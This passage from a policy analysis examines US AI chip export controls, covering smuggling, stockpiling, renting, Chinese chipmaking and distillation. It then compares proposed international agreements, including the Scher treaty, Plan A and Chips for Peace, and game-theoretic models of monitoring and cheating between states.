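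Suppliers worry more about losing business after the shortage ends. Chinese customers who have rewritten their software for another company's chips may not come back, and foreign manufacturers may avoid American parts to keep their products outside American rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research that warns of such "design-out" and of less revenue for American companies to spend on research. It also cites a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which examined thirty firms and found no negative effect on innovation. Two years is a short time to detect an effect, since companies plan research budgets well ahead and the AI boom was increasing them.

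Chip toolmakers are more exposed than Nvidia to losing sales in China. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the proposed ban covers machines that have fewer alternative buyers than Nvidia's chips do. The bill's sponsors have already softened a provision that would have forbidden toolmakers from servicing certain machines already in China, and toolmakers would now need permission instead.

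Suppliers have good reason to lobby even when the immediate loss is small. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. If licensed sales continued at $2.4 billion a quarter and half of that were profit (an illustrative margin), they would yield $4.8 billion a year in profit. Spending $5 million would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one year's sales by about a tenth of a percentage point.

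### Why suppliers don't look closely at buyers

American exporters are generally liable for a diverted shipment only if they knew, or had reason to know, where it was going. The Congressional Research Service notes that this "knowledge" standard limits their responsibility, though guidance on "red flags" requires them to make some checks.

In an illustrative case, a supplier would make a $600 million profit on an order, but there is a 30% chance that the buyer will send the chips to China. A thorough check would cost $1 million and show whether the buyer would do so. Checking would therefore give the supplier a 30% chance of having to refuse the order, an average loss of another $180 million. The supplier doesn't check, because that way it keeps the whole profit and can say that it didn't know.

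Suppose the supplier is liable whether or not it knew about a diversion, and the government detects one diversion in four. The fine has to exceed $2.4 billion before checking is worthwhile for the supplier. But if chips are so scarce that the supplier can sell a refused order to someone else at the same price, checking costs only the $1 million, and a fine of about $13 million is enough. A shortage is therefore a good time for a government to demand better checks, because suppliers lose less by refusing orders.

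The supply chain makes it easier for suppliers not to know who ends up with their chips. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build servers. Those companies sell the servers to cloud providers and data centres, which may resell them or rent them out. Each company deals with its own customers and may never have contact with the company at the end of the chain.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He traced the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

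Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists signs that might have prompted a closer look. According to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company and about three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

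Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang recalls that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025, after some attempts to inspect shipments failed. McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, so a supplier's refusal to sell may achieve little unless its customers refuse too. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to supply them.

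The hearing established that chips are smuggled, but not how many. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and didn't get a clear answer. McGuire considers the case, at the least, a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

Penalties have come slowly. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025, ten years after it began selling to a Chinese military university, and paid about $213 million over the sales.

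### Stockpiling and renting

Chinese companies often anticipate new export controls. The US government takes months to write a rule and sometimes issues temporary licences afterwards, which gives buyers time to stockpile chips. China has also helped them stockpile. In 2020 its competition authority made Nvidia agree to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors, as a condition of approving a takeover.

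Nearly all of this early buying is a response to the controls, but it mostly brings forward purchases that developers would have made later. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 chips a year and buys 30,000 just before a ban. Its purchases then fall to zero, but it already has the chips it planned to buy over the next three years. A study that compared sales before and after the ban would greatly exaggerate the immediate harm to the developer. The harm comes later, as the stock ages. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster just large enough for a frontier run today will be a fifth of the necessary size in a year.

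Excluded developers can rent chips instead of buying them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) names Southeast Asia as one place where Chinese companies rented restricted chips before the November rule. Chinese companies with customers abroad would have rented some capacity there even without the controls, to be near their users. The controls are a likelier reason for renting chips to train models, because where a model is trained hardly matters to its users.

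The new rule's limit, 12 million TPP or about 750 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one. A company could respond by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It couldn't easily use all 7,000 for a single large run, but at 40% of top speed each site could complete a run of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 64 days. The company could also use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, so the rule restricts frontier training more than the other work that makes a developer competitive.

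Rented chips are also better for the United States than smuggled ones because they stay where an inspector can find them and the owner can cut off the customer. If the rule drives Chinese developers from rented chips to smuggled or domestic ones, they will have less compute, but American officials will know less about the compute they still have.

The rules also do not stop companies from selling chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, and McGuire suggests that Megaspeed may have obtained some of its chips from one such firm. Licence requirements for named countries can push intermediaries into unlisted countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but that again takes time.

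### Chinese chips

The most important long-run question is whether China can make its own AI chips. Two estimates seem to give opposite answers. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the total computing power of the AI chips produced by Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, with that of Nvidia's. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will make up 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026.

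Both can be right, because the first compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, while the second describes a Chinese market that the controls have shrunk. Chinese chipmakers can win half of that market mainly because their best competitor isn't selling there.

The Council's result also depends on a forecast for Nvidia. If Huawei's production rises fivefold in two years but falls from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, Nvidia's output has to grow about twelvefold, assuming that Huawei's chips don't improve. A bottleneck at Nvidia's suppliers would make Huawei's relative decline less steep, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would reach only 40% of Nvidia's output.

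China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. In 2014 it set out a plan to lead the world at every stage of the supply chain by 2030, and its annual imports of American chipmaking equipment then rose from $1.4 billion to $6.8 billion by 2021. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a large group of domestic customers with no better option, which the plan had lacked. A developer that would have bought H100s now buys Huawei's chips, and its money and complaints help Huawei improve them.

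Banning chip sales to China raises demand for Chinese substitutes, while controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many of them Chinese factories can make. A ban on chips alone would therefore help China's chip industry. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, although Chinese companies also buy equipment from other countries.

The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used design firms as intermediaries to get some of its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC in Taiwan. Under the November rule, factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved the company that designed them. The rule also burdens designers with no connection to China. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for companies in Israel and other countries that don't qualify for automatic treatment.

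### Doing more with fewer chips

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that better methods have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, which they say ran on H20s that needed no licence at the time. DeepSeek then released R1, which was so capable for its training compute that many people concluded the controls were futile.

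BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, summarises the reply that developers need compute for more than the final training run. Researchers run many experiments to discover efficient methods, and serving customers takes chips too. DeepSeek's own leaders say a lack of compute holds them back compared with American companies.

The controls gave Chinese engineers a stronger reason to save compute, and they did specific work to get around the H800's slower links. But American companies have also been cutting their costs about tenfold a year. If Chinese developers cut theirs twelvefold a year (an illustrative figure), the controls could account for at most the remaining factor of 1.2. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could apply them to many more chips.

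Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is a cheaper way to catch up. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, and a House committee report on DeepSeek that April used the word "stealing" in its title. How much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's models is unknown. Scarce chips make distillation more attractive because they raise the price of the computing it saves. Saving ten million chip-hours is worth $20 million when a chip rents for $2 an hour and $40 million when it rents for $4. But distillation would be worth doing even without controls, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones.

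Limits on chip sales can't prevent distillation, because anyone with an account can copy a model's behaviour by asking it enough questions. To stop it, the developers of the copied models would have to check their customers and look for suspicious patterns of use. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since the student model depends on a stronger teacher. It could keep Chinese models within a few months of American ones however tight the limits on chips became.

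### What the studies and the model gap measure

The effect on research is hard to isolate because so much else changed after 2022. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies triple differencing to patent applications in China. It compares applications before and after American technology restrictions, in affected and unaffected fields, and from American and other foreign applicants. If, for example, American applications fell by 30% and other foreign ones by 10% in the affected fields, while both fell by 5% in the remaining fields, the estimated effect of the restrictions would be a fall of about 20 percentage points.

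The study found that American applications in the affected fields fell by between 12% and 90% relative to those from other regions. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to those at the European and international patent offices. The study suggests that a shrinking American market may also have given Chinese companies less reason to innovate, which would be a success for the controls. But the data also fit another explanation. Companies seek patents where they expect to sell, so those that have lost the American market may stop filing there. The figures are therefore better evidence that the two countries' technology sectors have separated than that either one invents less.

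China's lag in AI models is usually measured in months. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months between downloadable and closed models in cybersecurity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated three to six months shortly after the H200 decision. These estimates use different methods, so they can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

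The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, three months now bring as much progress as six used to. Public models don't show the full gap, because the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

Suppose a follower matches the leader's capabilities three months later using only better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. The follower would need about 56% of the compute the leader used. At MIRI's much higher estimate of 60-fold a year, it would need 36%. If the best Chinese developers train with much less than a third of the leaders' compute, algorithms alone can't explain a three-month gap. Distillation, benchmark scores that overstate Chinese models' capabilities, or chips that outsiders haven't counted would have to explain the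 rest.

Chinese compute is poorly measured. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. That figure counts chips by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia don't count as China's, and it may miss hidden clusters of smuggled chips. Much of the American lead also comes from American companies' far greater spending rather than from the controls.

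### Two theories and their predictions

Supporters of the controls argue that China's chip shortage should get worse, because Chinese factories can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's and AI needs more compute every year. They see Chinese developers' smuggling and renting of chips as evidence that the controls work, since developers wouldn't go to that trouble if they could easily find substitutes. On this view, the controls were worthwhile if they left Chinese companies running fewer experiments, serving fewer customers and deploying fewer AI agents than they otherwise would have, even though they didn't prevent DeepSeek's models.

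The Asia Society makes the opposing case that restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds while potentially eroding American companies' market share, revenue and capacity for research. A Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the same point about software, suggesting that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to economise. If so, the controls are ending China's temporary dependence on American chips and will leave the United States with a permanent competitor.

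| What to watch | If the controls work | If they backfire | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's computing output relative to Nvidia's | Falls or stays very low | Rises quickly | Forecast to fall from 5% to 2% by 2027 |
| Chinese demand when the US allows sales | Strong | Weak, as buyers have switched | Companies want the chips, but Beijing limits imports |
| American suppliers' revenue and research | Little change, as others buy the chips | Both decline | Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and the thirty-firm study found no harm |
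| Gap between the best models | Widens as AI needs more compute | Narrows | A few months, with no reliable trend |

So far, the evidence on chips and revenue favours supporters of the controls, while the evidence on models is ambiguous. But the two theories apply to different periods, and a control could hold China back for five years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in fifteen. Which effect matters more depends on when AI becomes decisive, and supporters who expect that soon will accept a much stronger Chinese chip industry later.

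The United States relaxed its control on H200 sales to China while much else stayed the same. This should have been a good test, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) found no sales by late February, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) found no shipments by May. The roundup reports that nearly 880,000 chips were approved, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all of them had been H200s, they would have equalled about 6% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January.

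Sales did begin later in the year. According to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter would cover only 80,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping. It gave no reason, according to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

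Chinese developers still wanted American chips after four years of controls, which suggests that they had not already switched to domestic ones. But selling them chips may not keep China dependent, because the Chinese government was willing to make them do without. By the autumn of 2026, its import limits were holding back more H200s than American licensing was. Beijing might have chosen self-reliance anyway, given its plans since 2014, but the controls gave it a strong argument for doing so.

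## Getting rival countries to join and stay in

No authority can order the United States or China to obey a treaty the way a government can order its own companies to obey a compute control. An agreement between the two countries therefore has to satisfy the participation constraint twice: each must expect to do better by joining than by racing and, after it joins, better by complying than by cheating or leaving.

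*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the rivalry as a game between a leading country and a follower, in which each either pauses or advances its frontier AI programme. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead alone. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Gan chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

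If both pause, each country has a 90% chance of keeping a stake worth 3, less the cost of 0.2, so it expects 2.5. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race. An agreement has to make secret advances unprofitable, and each country's share of the cost has to stay below 1.5.

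### What one country can do alone

Gan also simulates what happens if only the leader slows down. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It takes that long because 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause for up to a year without losing its lead. If it continues safety research during that year, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%.

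Some domestic limits make the world less safe. For example, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader's own models cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but if the follower is still racing, the global probability rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and the follower nearly catches up, with equally dangerous models. A rule that makes researchers use older models also raises the global probability, to 87%.

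Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff. Allocating 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety lowers the global probability to 41%. The much stricter 0.06% research share from Gan's model of competing companies would let the follower overtake the leader after about 14 months.

These results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. If it doesn't, the leader's 12-month pause reduces the global probability only from 99% to 94%.

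### A treaty to halt frontier training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would run through a joint Executive Council. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much compute. People could keep using existing models.

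The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, after four years the same chips could train in about three weeks a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

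Other countries matter because if only two countries halt, the next one could catch up, perhaps in a couple of years. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would be denied AI chips and could face sanctions.

The main benefit of a halt for the United States and China would be protection from disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade both countries to join. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller has little reason to sign, and even less to stay in for the decades the halt might last.

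### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let AI continue to advance under joint control. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the main steps:

1. Both countries take control of the supply of new chips, with inspectors from each in the other's factories.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side can audit.
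3. From the early 2030s, they train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both raise at the same rate.
4. In 2035, they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on making more powerful AI safe.
5. They restart in 2040 if the safety problems are solved.

The deal would also limit economic growth driven by AI. If one economy grew 150% a year and the other 100%, the first would pull ahead by a factor of nine in a decade and could overpower its rival. The two countries would therefore confine such growth to special zones that both monitored, and use permits to limit the production of robots and chips.

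China's main reason to join is that it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The American government joins because it can't safely slow its own companies while China continues. Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies, and the verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

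The AI Futures Project expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of three million H100s (an illustrative figure), the missing 1.5% would be 45,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days. The group estimates that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan has an end date partly for this reason and partly because treaties weaken over time. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons, for instance, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

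### Chips in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition that would start with the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to common standards, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from non-members. International experts and other members would check each country's compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly proposes that a country could import advanced chips only after an international agency had certified that country's rules.

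O'Keefe warns that benefits have to be generous enough to attract members without letting a country that defects keep them. Suppose complying costs a country $1 billion a year and membership gives it chips and services worth $3 billion a year. It gains $2 billion a year by joining. But if it receives five years' worth of chips at once, it can leave the next day, keep the chips and stop paying to comply. If other members instead rent it computing time in their own data centres, leaving costs it $3 billion a year in benefits and saves only $1 billion.

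This bargain is strongest with countries that can't make their own chips. It is much weaker with China, whose government was already limiting imports of Nvidia's chips in 2026. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member, but expects that if China's own chip industry succeeds, the scheme will be seriously weakened without China.

| | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A | Chips for Peace |
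|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | United States and China | United States and China | United States and its allies |
| Limit on AI | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, possibly for decades | Shared ceiling, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Common safety standards |
| Main reason to join | Fear of extinction | An end to the race, and a share of the benefits | Access to chips and models |
| Penalty for cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Shutdown or destruction of chips | Expulsion and loss of chips |

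### How long a pause can last

Plan A and the treaty both depend on catching a secret advance in time. In Gan's model, countries pay for monitoring that may uncover cheating at any moment. If it does so in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheat ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of a breakout worth 3.2. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught reaches about 32%:

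3.2 − 0.32 × (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 2.5

"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. A secret project that starts when the pause begins takes 12 months to catch up, and enough monitoring for a 32% chance of detecting it costs each country 0.86. But compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. Inspectors then have to find it faster, which costs more.

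| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The limit comes when the monitoring costs exactly what each gains from cooperating:

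shortest workable response time = 0.383 × 27 / 1.5 ≈ 6.89 months

The temptation to cheat is 0.383, the price of monitoring is 27, and the gain from cooperating is 1.5. The response time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
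| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement in effect lasts for the whole planned pause of 36 months, because a country that starts cheating after month 31.8 can't catch up before the leader restarts. Matched safety research also helps by cutting the risk that remains during a joint pause by about a third, which makes cooperating worth more and cheating less tempting. Countries would need to verify this research too, but the same inspectors might be able to do it.

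Closely matched countries have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are also equal in capability, whether an agreement can work depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. An agreement is possible until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, but no agreement works if six months is enough. Plan A would deliberately bring the two countries level, so a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute than Gan assumes.

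The dates are illustrative and can't be used to set a treaty's length. With the much higher risks from Gan's simulations, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less deadly, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

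The model also assumes that catching up with the paused leader is enough to win. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first. If only finishing first matters, this kind of cheating does not give the follower a decisive advantage. Even if cheating is deterred, a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

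### When inspections give too much away

Gan counts the cost of monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such secrets are the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but if they also reveal its weaknesses, the other side may do better by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. When no level of openness can show compliance without exposing too much, the two sides reach no agreement, even if both would prefer one.

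Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from a few cases how often other negotiations failed for the same reason.

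A small change to Gan's example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each country immediately loses 0.3 in security by opening its data centres to inspectors. It will then pay at most 1.2 for monitoring instead of 1.5. The shortest workable response time rises to 8.6 months, and the agreement fails at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

Large data centres have some of the features that make inspection safer. They are few, hard to hide and mostly owned by private companies. But the same chips may hold valuable models or do military work, and an inspector who learns a site's layout also learns how to attack it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Part of its solution is a jointly trusted data centre, similar to the isolated computers in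 Shavit's scheme.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a limit on the number or size of data centres would be easier to agree on than a limit on training, because satellites can detect the buildings but not what the chips inside are doing. Research bans would be harder still, since they involve monitoring people and ideas. One contributor to the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a version of Plan A that mainly restricts the supply of compute, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Such a limit would also slow Gan's clock, which runs because compute keeps growing.

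### Threatening a rival's data centres

In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is a return to the race. Plan A would also threaten the cheating country's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States stop them from running at any time. Rodriguez and Cox describe another option, in which each country builds new data centres within its rival's reach. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's chips without killing anyone or starting a world war.

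The threat of having its declared data centres destroyed gives each country a reason to comply, because a country that cheats could lose the chips that run its economy. The threat also makes a breakdown of the deal less dangerous, since chips built during the deal would not be available for a new race. But a rival can destroy only the chips it can locate. A secret project would use hidden chips, so destroying the declared data centres would punish the cheating country without stopping the project.

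The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a country able to trigger the destruction of both countries' chips could do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips. A reckless leader could also trigger the destruction in an ordinary dispute. In nuclear deterrence, radar can detect a missile launch, but evidence of a dangerous training run would be much more ambiguous, and experts might disagree about it for weeks.

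Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions and using force only as a last resort. Their treaty also has a dispute-resolution process meant to prevent unnecessary attacks. They would allow members to disrupt projects in countries that never signed, so some countries facing that threat would have had no say in the rules.

### Objections to Plan A

The same critique gives an example of the trouble Plan A could cause by lacking rules for deciding which uses of AI to allow. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. A country might refuse to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that they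 had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system, but that open research and mutual vulnerability would already improve on the present situation. Even if that is true, it gives a cautious government little reason to sign.

China may also see no need for a deal. The critic put the American lead in AI at about eight months and pointed out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. The author conceded that China would have less reason to join if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more. But both must want the deal at the same time. That is most likely when neither is confident of winning, which in Gan's model is also when a secret advance is hardest to respond to.

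The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a covert project winning at less than 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China's real aim could be to slow America down, in which case China would benefit from signing and cheating even if the covert project failed. But the deal would also slow China's declared programme and expose it to American inspectors, which weakens the objection.

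Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, it would release a huge compute overhang. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress is held back. Destroying the new chips would prevent a sudden jump, but only if both countries did it during a crisis.

Critics also disagree about research secrecy. Plan A would make AI research public so that each country could see what the other was doing. One commenter objected that somebody might then publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted strict limits on sharing research. A reply pointed out that if only the two governments shared the research, both would have the method and each could run it without the other knowing.

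Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the deal a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 2% to 8% chance that the deal happens and survives a decade intact. A plan with low odds can still be worthwhile if the alternatives are worse, but the low odds are a reason to prefer first steps that would help even without the full deal.

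*Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful. It compares Plan A with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and finds the arguments against a deal no stronger now than they were then. But the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the Baruch Plan, and they first agreed to limit their strategic weapons more than 20 years later.

### Where the two governments stand

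In late 2026, the US and Chinese governments were both acting as if they expected to compete. President Trump opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the White House accord covered only American companies and set no limit on the speed of AI development. The United States was also tightening its controls on chips for China.

American diplomacy was closer to O'Keefe's starting point, a coalition of friendly countries, than to a deal with China. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Such a coalition could later require its members to adopt common safety rules.

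China's policy was to depend less on American technology, and its limits on H200 imports reduced the influence the United States could gain by offering chips. In 2024, O'Keefe saw some openness in Beijing to preventing an AI race from ending in catastrophe. But it is much easier for a government to say it wants to avoid disaster than to agree to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt.

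They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding limits as political support grows. The two governments could, for example, exchange lists of their largest data centres, which each side can already check by satellite. This would reveal few secrets and commit neither side to slowing down, but it would let them practise checking each other's claims before they had to rely on them.
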